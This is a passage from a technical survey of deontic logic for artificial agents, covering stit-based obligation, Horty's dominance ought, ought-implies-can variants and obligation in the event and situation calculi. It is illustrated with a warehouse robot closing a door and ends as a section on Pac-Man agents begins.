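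The strict grammar can express the safety officer's duty to impose a duty on the robot, as O[officer: O[robot: closed]]. It also allows O[guard: [robot: closed]], which gives a guard the duty to make the robot see to it that the door is closed. The guard cannot fulfill this duty, at least when guard and robot choose at the same moment. Belnap assumes that agents choosing at the same moment are independent, so every choice open to one is compatible with every choice open to the others. Suppose the guard's choice guaranteed that the robot sees to it that the door is closed. The robot could still make any of its own choices, so all of them would have to guarantee a closed door. The door would then be closed on every history, and under the deliberative definition nobody would be seeing to it.

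### Belnap's defense

Belnap defends the restriction by arguing that it exposes hidden assumptions in questions deontic logicians had long asked, rather than by giving a single proof. One such question is whether prohibiting something is the same as obliging someone not to do it. Under the restriction, this question is ill-formed until someone says which stit sentence "not doing it" stands for, and the moon example shows that there may be no such sentence.

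They also ask whether obligations pass to logical consequences. Belnap replies that one should first ask what follows from a stit sentence. In his example, a helper who sees to the bandaging of an injured man does not thereby see to his being injured, because the injury was already settled when the helper chose. This gives a new answer to the Good Samaritan paradox. "There is an injured man" cannot stand after O, and "the helper sees to it that there is an injured man" does not follow from the premise. Castañeda needed a second category of expression to get this result.

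The answer does not extend to Ross's paradox. An agent whose choice guarantees that the letter is posted also guarantees that it is posted or burned. Under deliberative stit, the agent therefore also sees to it that the letter is posted or burned, as long as it might have been neither posted nor burned.

Belnap deals with sentences like "the door ought to be closed" in a footnote. He writes that some people think there is no such thing as an ought-to-be, and that they are probably right, but that in any case his thesis concerns the ought-to-do. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a grammar designed for other sentences does not show that the ought-to-be sentences in a specification are defective.

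### Being in one's office

McNamara (2004), in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, argues against the thesis even for obligations that belong to a particular person. In one example, from Krogh and Herrestad, a manager must ensure that the board receives a financial statement every month, and a zealous assistant sends it without being asked. The assistant seems to have fulfilled the manager's obligation. Similarly, if you are obliged to be in Boston tomorrow and kidnappers take you there, you are where you had to be through no action of your own.

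McNamara argues that not all my obligations are obligations to bring something about myself. If they were, nobody else could fulfill them, but other people can fulfill some of them.

A defender of the restriction can deny the second premise. Perhaps the assistant removed the occasion for the manager's obligation rather than fulfilling it, as a gust of wind does when it shuts the door before the robot can. McNamara concedes that the argument is not conclusive, but says that a defender who does this needs a more complicated account of fulfillment than the usual one. For software this is a small complication, since a compliance log would need a third entry, "lapsed", beside "fulfilled" and "violated".

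The examples about character are harder to explain away. Suppose John Doe is obliged to be a cooperative person, and already is one. He cannot have a duty to become cooperative, and he doesn't seem to have a duty to make efforts to stay that way, since it takes him no effort. The sentence "I'm obligated to be here", said in one's office, has the same form, though the duty to be there usually comes from a duty to do something there.

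McNamara therefore reverses the order of explanation. The basic notion is being obliged to be such that p, and an obligation to act is the special case in which p says that one brings something about. The definitions use three further pieces:

- PRp: as things stand, it is predetermined for Doe that p, meaning that p is true in every outcome consistent with Doe's present abilities and disabilities.
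- d: all the demands on Doe are met.
- BAp: Doe brings it about that p.

"Doe is obliged to be such that p", written OBp, means PR(d → p), which says that p is true in every outcome still open in which Doe's responsibilities are met. "Doe is obliged to bring it about that p" is written OB(BAp).

If the robot takes Doe's place, OB(closed) gives it a duty that a gust of wind can satisfy, though the robot is still responsible if the door stays open. OB(BA closed) gives it a duty that only the robot can satisfy. SDL can't express either duty.

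The definitions also show when the weaker duty, that the door be closed, implies the stronger duty, that the robot close it. Suppose it is predetermined that the door will be closed only if the robot closes it, perhaps because there is no wind and nobody else is in the warehouse. The door is closed in every outcome in which the demands are met, and the robot closes it in every outcome in which it is closed, so OB(BA closed) follows.

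The drawback of McNamara's first system is that it makes anything predetermined obligatory, because a sentence that is true in all the open outcomes is also true in those where the demands are met. If tonight's eclipse is certain, the robot is obliged to be such that the moon is eclipsed. McNamara describes this system as a considerable idealization and then presents weaker ones that allow conflicts between obligations. Anyone applying the analysis to a machine would probably add the condition that what is obligatory might fail to happen.

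### The gambler

The restriction so far limits what may follow O. The philosopher John Horty showed that a sentence can meet it and still get the wrong truth value. In his example, an agent can bet $5 on a coin toss, double or nothing.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse | 5 | 5 |

The obvious way to combine stit with SDL is to read "the agent ought to gamble" as "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that she gambles". SDL's ideal worlds become the histories of greatest value through a moment, and Op is true at that moment if p is true on all of them. The best history here, worth 10, is the one where the agent gambles and the coin lands heads. She gambles by her own choice on that history, so O[agent: gamble] is true.

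But surely she has no duty to gamble. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book of the same name, adds that the result does not depend on the odds, which makes it even stranger. Even if her chance of winning is one in a million, the best history is still one in which she bets. *Session 10* (2019), course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, sets the loss at 20 and reaches the same verdict. It also records two odd consequences: it ought to be that she wins, and it ought to be that she sees to it that she does not see to it that she wins. Both are true because she wins in the best history, but no choice of hers could guarantee the win.

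O[agent: gamble] is an acceptable translation of "It ought to be that she gambles" on one reading, wistful and a little unnatural, which describes how the evening would go if everything went well. The example refutes the claim that this sentence means the same as "she ought to gamble". Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, draws this conclusion about the whole tradition that identifies what an agent ought to do with what ought to be the case about the agent.

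Bartha points out that the numbers measure only the gambler's money. If the bookmaker's gains and losses count equally, every outcome is worth the same and the example no longer works. Bartha suggests replacing it with a decision about whether to allow research that might bring everyone cheap energy or might do terrible harm. This example has the same structure, but no bookmaker gains from the harm.

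### The dominance ought

In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) had already proposed a replacement based on decision theory. It is based on a comparison of the agent's choices instead of on the best history. When the agent has finitely many choices, the definition has four steps.

1. Divide the possibilities into cases that the agent's choice does not affect. In Horty's theory these are the combinations of choices that the other agents may make.
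2. One choice weakly dominates another if, in every case, each of its outcomes is at least as good as each outcome of the other.
3. It strongly dominates the other if it weakly dominates it and the reverse is not true.
4. A choice is optimal if no alternative strongly dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p.

Logicians write the result as ⊙[agent: p]. The gambling example has only one case because it involves no other agents. Gambling may yield 10 or 0, and refusing yields 5. Neither option dominates the other, because gambling can turn out better or worse than refusing. Both are therefore optimal, and the agent has neither a duty to gamble nor a duty to refuse. Treating heads and tails as separate cases would give the same answer.

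The division into cases matters when other agents are involved. The Bochum notes describe a student who can study or slack while an administrator picks a strict or a lenient examiner. Slacking under the lenient examiner may turn out better than studying under the strict one, so comparing outcomes without holding the examiner fixed doesn't show which choice is better. But under either examiner the student does better by studying, so studying is the only optimal choice and the student ought to study.

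The cases must be independent of the agent's choice. Suppose that for a student, studying is worth 4 with a pass and 0 with a fail, while slacking is worth 6 and 2. Slacking is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails, but this is a bad reason to slack, because studying makes a pass more likely. If studying gives an 80 percent chance of passing and slacking 10 percent, studying is worth 3.2 on average and slacking 2.4. Horty's definition avoids this mistake because its cases are the choices of other agents, not the outcomes.

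In O[agent: p], the operator and the stit sentence have separate meanings. O ranges over the best histories, and the stit sentence is true or false on each. The definition of ⊙[agent: p] covers the whole expression and gives ⊙ no meaning in front of a bare sentence, so the restriction to agency is now part of the operator's meaning instead of a rule about its complements.

The new operator keeps some of SDL's features. Horty describes it as normal, meaning that it obeys axiom K and the rule of necessitation. With Chellas's stit, the agent therefore ought to see to it that two and two make four. Ross's inference also remains valid, because if every optimal choice guarantees that the letter is posted, every optimal choice guarantees that it is posted or burned. In *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, van Berkel (2023) credits Murakami with a 2005 proof that Horty's logic is decidable,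 so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is valid.

Dominance also extends to groups, which matters when assigning duties to a team. In another Bochum example, Rick and Morty are organizing a party and should get both A and B to come.

| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick slacks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

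Two men each have a duty to invite A or B, but neither has a duty to invite A in particular. As a group, they ought to see to it that both guests are invited. If both men invite A, each has done everything he individually ought to do, but the group has failed because neither invited B. Two robots with one delivery each to make could fail in the same way, even though a log of individual violations would be empty.

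The main weakness of dominance is that it ignores probability. Even if the coin came up tails 99 times in 100, the agent would have no duty to keep her $5. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) replaces optimal choices with those that have the greatest expected value by the agent's own estimate. For a fair coin, both choices have an expected value of 5, so the result is the same as under dominance. If she puts the chance of heads at 60 percent, gambling is worth 6 and she ought to gamble. At 40 percent, it is worth 4 and she ought to refuse.

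Ignorance causes another difficulty. Suppose the coin has already landed and lies under a cup. The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refuse, with the same payoffs as before. If the coin shows heads, she ought to bet on heads, because that is certain to pay 10. If it shows tails, she ought to bet on tails. Both bets are gambling, so she ought to gamble either way, and she can work this out without lifting the cup, even though she would be guessing which bet to make. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) accepts that she knows this, but classifies it as knowledge of an objective ought. What she subjectively ought to do depends on which situations she can tell apart, and in that sense she has no duty to gamble. An instruction to a robot with imperfect sensors should presumably use the subjective ought, whereas an investigator looking back with full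 information might want the objective one.

### Does English settle it?

McNamara and Horty both rely on how "ought" sentences sound, and philosophers of language disagree about what the word contributes. "Luckless Larry ought to win the lottery" is naturally read as saying that a win would be only fair after so much bad luck, not that Larry should do anything. "Larry ought to buy a hat", by contrast, is advice to Larry. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, sorts explanations of this contrast into those that place the ambiguity in the complement of "ought" and those that place it in "ought" itself.

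The complement view applies the stit analysis to English. "Ought" always applies to a sentence, and when it gives advice, that sentence contains a silent "sees to it that". One piece of evidence for some difference between "ought" in advice and its other uses is that dancing with someone is symmetrical but the duty to do so is not. If Tom promised Bill a dance and has ignored him all night, Tom ought to dance with Bill, but "Bill ought to dance with Tom" sounds wrong. With a stit, the two sentences have different forms, O[Tom: they dance] and O[Bill: they dance].

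Mark Schroeder objects that this view predicts readings that do not exist. If a silent stit could appear anywhere in an English sentence, "Larry ought to win the lottery" should also be able to mean that Larry ought to see to it that he wins, perhaps by bribing someone. Hardly anyone hears it that way. Schroeder himself holds that English has two words "ought" with different grammar. One relates a person to an action, much as "wants" does in "Larry wants to win". The other works like "seems" in "Larry seems to be winning", where "seems" applies to the whole claim that Larry is winning rather than to Larry.

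The objection is less clear for other sentences. The Bochum notes discuss "Albert ought to win the medal", which can mean either that he deserves it or that he had better train hard and win it for his team. The second reading is natural, perhaps because training gives Albert some influence over the result. Even on that reading, a literal stit is too strong, since Albert cannot guarantee a medal. The notes therefore assign him a duty to see to it that he performs at his best, and treat the medal as something that merely ought to happen.

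John Broome also distinguishes two kinds of ought, but by ownership. Alison owns the ought in "Alison ought to get a sun hat", while Alex does not own the ought in "Alex ought to get a severe punishment". According to Skibra, ownership in Broome's sense does not require control over one's action. An owned ought is therefore close to McNamara's obligation to be such that p, which has an owner but need not concern anything the owner does.

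Skibra accepts the objections to the silent stit but defends the complement view in another form. Linguists use the term "coercion" for the way languages repair combinations that would otherwise not fit together. For example, listeners understand "She began the book" by supplying an activity such as reading. Skibra argues that a similar process adds an agent to the complement of "ought", giving a structure like OUGHT[agent = x: …], and that independent facts about grammar explain when this happens. If that is right, logicians who put O in front of an agency operator were close to the structure of English.

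In *The Onus in 'Ought'*, Almotahari and Rabern present a problem that no operator inside the complement seems to solve. Their example is an old principle of Greek ethics, that one ought to be wronged by another person rather than wrong them. A warehouse version is the rule that a robot ought to be bumped by another robot rather than bump it. Suppose two robots, A and B, meet in a narrow aisle.

1. Applied to A: it ought to be that B bumps A rather than that A bumps B.
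2. Applied to B: it ought to be that A bumps B rather than that B bumps A.
3. On the ideal-worlds reading, line 1 is true only if, among the worlds where one bumps the other, the best are worlds where B does the bumping and A does not.
4. Line 2 is true only if the best of those same worlds are ones where A does the bumping and B does not.

So the rule contradicts itself, although anyone can understand it and most people could follow it. Adding "B sees to it that" and "A sees to it that" does not remove the conflict, because there is still only one ranking of worlds and the two lines require opposite orderings. Placing "sees to it that" elsewhere can make the rule consistent, but it changes the rule. One such placement would require each robot to see to it that the other bumps it, which Almotahari and Rabern call masochism in the human case.

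They conclude that either "ought" is ambiguous or its basic meaning concerns a particular person's obligations, and they leave open which. If it is ambiguous, and the same pattern turns up in other languages and with other words like "may", one has to explain why. If it always concerns a particular person's obligations, one has to explain sentences like "nobody ought to die of hunger", which seem to place a duty on no one in particular.

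The problem is simpler to fix in a formal language. Writing the agent on the operator, as in O_A and O_B, allows a separate ranking for each robot, so the two instances no longer conflict. Horty's ⊙ names an agent but still uses one set of values for all agents, so it would also need Bartha's suggestion that the values of histories may vary between agents.

### How much control a duty presupposes

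Definitions that use choices let us state exactly what an agent must be able to do before it can have a duty. Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon compare ten versions of "ought implies can" in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*. In the table, O_r means "it ought to be the case for the robot that", p is "the door is closed", ◇ means "on some history through the present moment", and [r] is Chellas's stit for the robot. The last column shows each condition applied to the windy night, where the robot can push or wait.

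| If O_r p, then … | Formula | In terms of the door | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬O_r ¬p | The robot has no duty that it be open | Depends on its duties |
| Actual possibility | ◇p | It may end up closed | Yes |
| Ability | ◇[r]p | Some choice of the robot's guarantees that it is closed | Yes, pushing |
| Violability | ◇¬p | It may end up open | Yes |
| Refrainability | ◇[r]¬[r]p | The robot can avoid guaranteeing that it is closed | Yes, waiting |
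| Opportunity | ◇p & ◇¬p | It may end up either way | Yes |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[r]p & ◇p & ◇¬p | The robot can guarantee that it is closed, and it may end up open | Yes |
| Control | ◇[r]p & ◇[r]¬p | The robot can guarantee either result | No |
| Normative possibility | O_r ◇p | It ought to be possible for it to be closed | Depends on its duties |
| Normative ability | O_r ◇[r]p | The robot ought to be able to guarantee that it is closed | Depends on its duties |

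Requiring only actual possibility is a weak constraint, since the robot could then have a duty that a gust shuts the door or that the moon is eclipsed. McNamara's first system is about as permissive. It requires that Doe's meeting all his responsibilities be consistent with his abilities, but not that he be able to meet them all himself, because he may have left the last step of a project to an assistant.

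Horty's theory requires ability, since an agent has a dominance duty only if some optimal choice guarantees the result. Ability alone allows empty duties, such as a duty that the door be closed or not closed, which every choice fulfills. Violability excludes these. Van Berkel and Lyon introduce refrainability as a stronger requirement, meant to make the violation depend on the agent's choice, but with Chellas's stit the formulas for violability and refrainability are equivalent. If the door is open on some history, the choice containing that history does not guarantee a closed door, so a robot that makes that choice refrains from guaranteeing one. In this sense, even a robot with no real choice can "refrain" from causing an eclipse.

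Control is too demanding a condition for most practical purposes. The robot can guarantee that the door is closed, but it cannot guarantee that the door is open, because a gust may shut it while the robot waits. If duties required control, the mere chance of wind would free the robot from its duty to close the door. It is more sensible to combine ability with opportunity, so that the robot has a duty whenever it can secure the result and the result is not already certain.

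That version still depends on guarantees. If the latch fails once in a thousand pushes, the robot has no choice that guarantees a closed door, so its duty disappears under every reading that includes ability. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) distinguishes ensuring a result from admitting it, which means leaving it possible. Suppose two factories discharge a pollutant into the same river, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day. The upstream factory may discharge up to 60 grams. The other factory ensures that the fish survive if it discharges 20 grams, but only admits their survival if it discharges 60, because the fish die if the upstream factory discharges more than 40. A regulation that permits any amount "as long as the fish is not killed" could therefore set the second factory's limit at 40 grams, if it must ensure survival, or at 100, if it need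 only admit it.

If the upstream factory could discharge 120, nothing the other factory did would ensure the fish's survival, so a duty to ensure it would lapse under the ability reading. A duty only to leave survival possible would still forbid the other factory from discharging more than 100. Neither duty is quite what a regulator wants, because there are many degrees of risk between a guarantee and a bare possibility. In the door example, one can restore the duty by changing its content. The robot ought to see to it that the chance of an open door is below one in a hundred, which it can guarantee by pushing.

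The two normative readings, which van Berkel and Lyon trace to Jaakko Hintikka among others, apply when an agent has lost an ability it should have. A robot with a broken arm cannot close the door tonight, but it may still have a duty to close it if it ought to be able to. That would be a reason to blame whoever skipped the maintenance, provided the specification identifies whose duty it was to maintain the arm.

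## Robot reasoning languages: action events, programs and states

Stit logics describe an action only by what it guarantees, but a robot usually has a list of named routines such as *close* and *unlock*. AI researchers have two long-established formalisms for reasoning about named actions. The event calculus records which events happen when and which properties hold as a result. The situation calculus represents a situation as the sequence of actions that led to it. In both, a fluent is a property that actions can change, such as whether a door is open.

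The three designs below add obligations to these formalisms. One applies obligations to events in which an agent acts, another to programs, and the third to formulas about the state of the world.

### Obligations on action events

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) comes from Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. It adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give obligations this form:

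O(a, t, φ, (¬)happens(action(a*, α), t′))

| Symbol | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| a | The agent that has the obligation | The robot |
| t | When the agent has it | 9:00 |
| φ | The condition under which it applies | The door is open |
| α | A type of action | Closing the door |
| action(a*, α) | The event of the agent's doing α | The robot's closing the door |
| happens(…, t′) | That event occurs at time t′ | It occurs at 9:01 |
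| (¬) | An optional "not" | Left out |

With these values, the formula means that at 9:00 the robot has an obligation, if the door is open, to close it at 9:01.

The star on the second *a* seems to mark self-reference. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, which uses a version of the same calculus, describes the calculus as having an "indirect indexical", a device for attributing to someone a thought they would express with "I". On that reading, a* has to be the same agent as the first *a*.

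The condition φ can be any formula, and so can the object of belief, B(a, t, φ), or of knowledge, K(a, t, φ). The last argument of O must be a sentence in which the agent performs a certain type of action at a certain time, or the negation of such a sentence. So the robot can believe that the door is closed, that the guard closed it, or that the moon is eclipsed, but it can only be obliged to do something, such as close the door, or not to do it. In the 2017 grammar, desire applies only to sentences in which a fluent holds, so the robot can want the door to be closed but cannot want to close it.

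"The door ought to be closed" is therefore ungrammatical, as are an obligation on the guard that the robot close the door and an obligation to have an obligation. A safety officer's duty to impose a duty on the robot has to be written as a duty to perform an action of ordering.

The obligation operator's last argument is more limited than the restriction requires, because it cannot contain "and", "or" or "some". "Close the door or call the guard" therefore needs its own action type. "Close the door at some time before noon" is harder to express, because "at some time" belongs inside the obligation. If we put it outside, the formula means that there is a particular minute before noon at which the robot must close the door.

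### Why the paradoxes do not arise

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their two-place operator blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic, and *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh 2018) repeats the claim. The condition φ is only part of the reason, because the operator's last place also accepts only a single event. Ross's conclusion, that one ought to post the letter or burn it, joins two events with "or", and the usual first premise of the Good Samaritan puzzle joins two with "and", so both are ungrammatical. The same restriction also rules out legitimate choices between actions.

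The published rules of inference matter at least as much. Most of the paradoxes need a rule that derives a duty to do one thing from a duty to do another. None of the published rules does this, so the calculus would avoid those paradoxes whatever its obligations applied to. It also can't make harmless inferences of this kind, such as deriving a duty to close the door from a duty to close it gently.

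The rules connect obligations to intentions. If an agent believes φ, believes that it has a certain obligation under φ, and does have that obligation, then it knows that it intends to fulfill it. Under a second rule, an agent later perceives whatever it intended. Since perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true, a robot that knows its duty always fulfills it. Adding the fact that the robot left the door open produces a contradiction. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. To log violations, one would have to drop the second rule or assume that the robot never knew about its duty.

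### The double-effect test

The doctrine of double effect is a principle about when an agent may do something that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord break it down into five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a fixed amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
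5. The agent would rather not have to act at all.

They leave the fifth condition out of the test because it requires reasoning about how things might have been. They later built a system for such reasoning in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017).

Under the first condition, which contains the obligation clause, an action passes if the reasoner cannot derive an obligation not to do it. (The printed formula has an extra negation, so an action would fail if one could prove that it was *not* forbidden.) The condition treats the absence of a prohibition as enough for permission, which von Wright came to think was a mistake. A practical problem is that first-order logic is undecidable, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note, so no program can establish in every case that a proof does not exist.

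They tried the test on two trolley problems from a set of 19 that psychologists had used with human subjects. In both, a trolley is heading for two people who cannot move. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, killing that person and stopping the trolley. Each death counts as −1, and the good has to outweigh the bad by more than 0.5.

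Switching passed, and pushing failed only the fourth condition, that the bad effect must not be a means to the good one. To check this, the program removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and tests whether the good effect still follows. Without the third person, switching still saves the two on the main track, but pushing does not because there is nobody to push. Simulating a scenario took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, with fewer than 40 formulas. The means check took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing.

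These verdicts match what the doctrine is supposed to give, but they are not evidence for restricting obligation to actions, because obligation does not appear in the condition that separates the two cases. The setup counts against the restriction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the agent a duty to save the two people, and they write its content as "the first is never dead, and the second is never dead". This is a conjunction of two sentences about states, which their own grammar does not allow as the last argument of O.

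They needed it because the agent gets its intentions from its duties, and the third condition requires the agent to intend a good *effect*. A duty to pull the switch would give the agent only the intention to pull the switch. Adding a rule that whoever intends an action intends its effects would make the agent intend the third person's death too, so switching would fail along with pushing.

### Obligations on programs

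*Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) applies obligations to programs in GOLOG, a language for controlling robots and other agents. A GOLOG program can put actions in sequence, leave a choice between them, or test a fact before acting. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. Both δ and γ are programs, though in this version each is limited to a single action.

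Action terms have a slot for how the agent performs the action. The term close(door; {gently}) means closing the door gently, and close(door; {}) covers every way of closing it. For example, nobody minds if you let a door slam in a noisy factory, but in a library you should close it gently.

Claßen and Delgrande also need to combine and negate programs. Doing two programs jointly means acting in a way that both allow. If one allows walking or singing and the other allows singing or talking, the agent has to sing. The agent still performs only one action at a time. They define not doing a one-action program as doing some other single action, so standing still has to count as an action. They reject using the full complement of a program as its negation, because traveling back in time would then be one way of not eating a pizza.

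### Ranking possible futures

The rules rank what the agent might do next. One example uses two rules with the same structure as the gentle murder puzzle: do not close the door, and if you do close it, close it gently.

1. The robot can satisfy both rules together only by doing something other than closing the door. Those actions get rank 0, the best.
2. The second rule's condition is that the robot closes the door, which it cannot do while satisfying both rules. Claßen and Delgrande call such a rule exceptional. They keep the exceptional rules and set the others aside.
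3. Closing the door gently satisfies the remaining rule but not the first one, so it gets rank 1.
4. Closing it in any other way gets rank 2.

This order is sensible, and it implies no duty to close the door. But the restriction to actions does not explain these results. Claßen and Delgrande took the method from work on default reasoning, where the rules connect ordinary sentences, and replaced the sentences with programs. The original method gives the same three ranks if we write the rules as sentences about what the robot does.

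Their answer to Ross's paradox does not depend on the restriction either. They define γ as obligatory given δ when the outcomes of γ are exactly the best outcomes of δ. Posting the letter can then be obligatory without "post it or burn it" being obligatory, because the outcomes of burning it are not among the best. The drawback, which a definition of obligation in Segerberg's logic also had, is that any two programs that are obligatory under the same condition must have the same outcomes. If the best thing the robot can do is close the door gently, then closing it gently is obligatory but closing it is not, since some ways of closing it are worse.

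The ranking method can also favor avoiding the situations that exceptions cover. In one of Claßen and Delgrande's examples, an agent ought not to eat with its hands, except that it ought to eat pizza with its hands. Eating pizza by hand gets rank 1 because it breaks the general rule, so the agent does better not to eat pizza at all. They attribute this to the method's origins in reasoning about what is normal. Similarly, a robot that must close doors gently, except for fire doors, which it must slam, would prefer to leave the fire doors alone.

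### From ranks to plans

To guide planning, Claßen and Delgrande keep a running total of the ranks of the actions taken, and the planner looks for a way to complete its task with the lowest total. The rules become part of the ordinary description of what actions do, so an existing planner can follow them without extra machinery for reasoning about obligations. This is probably the most useful feature of the design for an engineer. It depends more on having a number for each step than on restricting obligations to actions, since a planner could also add a penalty for every step at which the door is open.

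Because the total is the sum of the ranks, closing the door gently twice adds as much to it as slamming it once. The robot cannot lower the total later, even by repairing a shelf it has damaged.

A rule can also test facts, as in "if the door is open, close it". But Claßen and Delgrande show that the conversion works under conditions that exclude rules testing fluents, such as whether the door is open. Anyone using this rule would need a separate argument that the planner's totals are correct.

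Tests can also bring states back into the agent's obligations. The grammar allows the program "check that the door is closed, then do anything", and one can write a rule that the robot should always do it. If the door is open, no action satisfies this rule, not even closing the door, because the test comes before the action. The method then assigns no rank to anything the robot could do, even though the rule looks like a way of saying that the door ought to be closed.

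In the 2020 system, duties about what comes before or after an action cover only the step immediately before or after it. In its version of Chisholm's story, the best course is to tell the neighbors and then immediately help them. Helping without telling them ranks the same as staying home without telling them, which seems too harsh on the helper.

Claßen and Delgrande relax some of these limits in a follow-up, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions* (2021). It allows rules about what the agent will do within a given number of steps, such as a duty for the robot to close the door within ten steps. But the method applies the rule at every step, so a robot that has just closed the door has a new duty to close it within ten steps, unless the rule includes a condition.

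The follow-up also negates longer programs, using Meyer's account of what it means not to do a sequence. As a result, an agent can sometimes carry out a program and its negation at the same time. Suppose the program's first part is either to knock or to knock and then ring, and its second part is to close the door. A robot that knocks, rings and closes the door has carried out the program. It has also carried out the negation, because knocking alone would have completed the first part, and the robot then rang instead of closing the door. Claßen and Delgrande point out that Meyer's original system already allows this.

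### Obligations on states

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) also uses the situation calculus, but applies obligation to formulas about the state of the world. It focuses mainly on legal contracts, where one party's action often creates a duty. In its running example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires a duty to get it locked again.

Oblg(φ, s) means that φ is obligatory in situation s. As in SDL, it is true if φ is true in every situation that is accessible from s, where the accessible situations take the place of ideal worlds. What is new is that actions can change which situations are accessible. For example:

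| Time | What the agent does | Effect on its duties |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Goes to the door | None |
| 30 | Unlocks it | Creates a duty that the door be locked |
| 40 | Locks it | Ends that duty and creates a duty that a manager be notified |
| 50 | Notifies a manager | Ends the second duty |

Between times 30 and 40, the duty must persist whatever else the agent does. This is a version of the frame problem, which is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. The situation calculus handles it by giving each fluent an axiom that states when it is true after an action. Kalala and colleagues use the axiom for *locked* to control the duty as well, so the duty continues after an action that leaves the door unlocked and ends after one that leaves it locked. They state this as a three-part theorem on how obligations begin, persist and end.

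Using a state as the content of the duty is convenient because the fluent's axiom determines when the duty ends. A duty to perform an action could persist in the same way, but someone would have to add a fluent that records whether the agent has performed it.

The published axioms need some repairs. Under the axiom for *locked* as written, pressing a button unlocks the door, but the action *unlock* does not. The door is therefore still locked after the agent performs *unlock*, and the duty ends at the next action unless that action is pressing the button. An extra clause would fix this.

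The axiom for ending duties has a deeper problem. One accessible situation in which the door is unlocked would be enough to end a duty that it be locked, but the axiom keeps only situations in which it is unlocked. Suppose for simplicity that locking the door creates no further duty. By the definition of Oblg, an agent that has just locked the door then has a duty that it be unlocked. The accessible situations are also supposed to result from locking the door, so it can't be unlocked in any of them, and with no accessible situations left, everything is obligatory.

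Even with these repairs, Oblg would keep SDL's rule of inheritance and therefore Ross's paradox. Robert Demolombe and Andreas Herzig had earlier ranked situations by how ideal they were, and Kalala and colleagues removed the ranking to simplify the theory. They leave to future work the duties that arise from violations, for which Claßen and Delgrande's ranking is most useful.

### Duties over time

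An earlier paper about the same door, *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025), distinguishes duties by how they relate to time. Besides achievement and maintenance obligations, it covers duties that apply at a single moment and duties that remain in force after their deadline. States suit these distinctions well, since a door can stay locked for an hour but locking it takes only a moment.

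However, some of the definitions conflate having a duty with fulfilling it. The definition of a maintenance obligation requires φ to be both obligatory and true throughout a period. If the door is unlocked for a minute, then there was never a maintenance obligation to keep it locked. The conditions for violation, by contrast, require φ to be false but don't require it to have been obligatory. Since a violation makes an action of compensation possible, an agent could compensate somebody for an unlocked door that it never had a duty to lock.

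### The same door in each language

| Duty or event | Action events | Programs | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The door ought to be closed" | Ungrammatical | Only as a test before acting | Yes |
| "If the door is open, close it" | Yes | Yes | Only as a duty that it be closed |
| "Close it gently" | Needs its own action type | Yes | Needs a fluent for the manner |
| "Close it before a deadline" | No | Within a number of steps, in the 2021 version | Yes |
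| Does the formula name the agent? | Yes | No | No |
| The robot runs *close* but the latch fails | Duty fulfilled | Duty fulfilled | Duty continues |

The entries for the failed latch assume that *close* names the robot's routine. Based on these entries, states are the better choice if the designer cares whether the door ends up closed, while action events and programs are better for checking whether the robot did what it was told.

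The row about naming the agent matters when the guard closes the door before the robot does. In DCEC, the guard's closing the door is a different event from the robot's closing it, so it cannot fulfill the robot's duty. If the duty applies only when the door is open at 9:01, the robot has no duty, because the door is already closed. If the duty applies whenever the door was open at 9:00, the robot has failed. Claßen and Delgrande consider only one agent and leave its name out, so if the guard's action appears in the sequence as *close*, it looks like the robot's own.

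Kalala and colleagues describe the duty to lock the door as requiring the robot to lock it itself. Their formula requires only that the door be locked, so the duty ends when the guard locks it. That result may be right for a warehouse, but it doesn't match their description. They could express the duty they describe by adding a fluent such as "the robot has locked the door", which is a property of the state that also records the robot's action.

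## Pac-Man agents forbidden to eat ghosts

The warehouse robot has a routine called *close*, so a rule about closing doors names something it can do. But many rules people write contain verbs that match nothing in a machine's program. A group at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, encountered this problem in experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man. The group's main test rule, introduced by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues in 2019, was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

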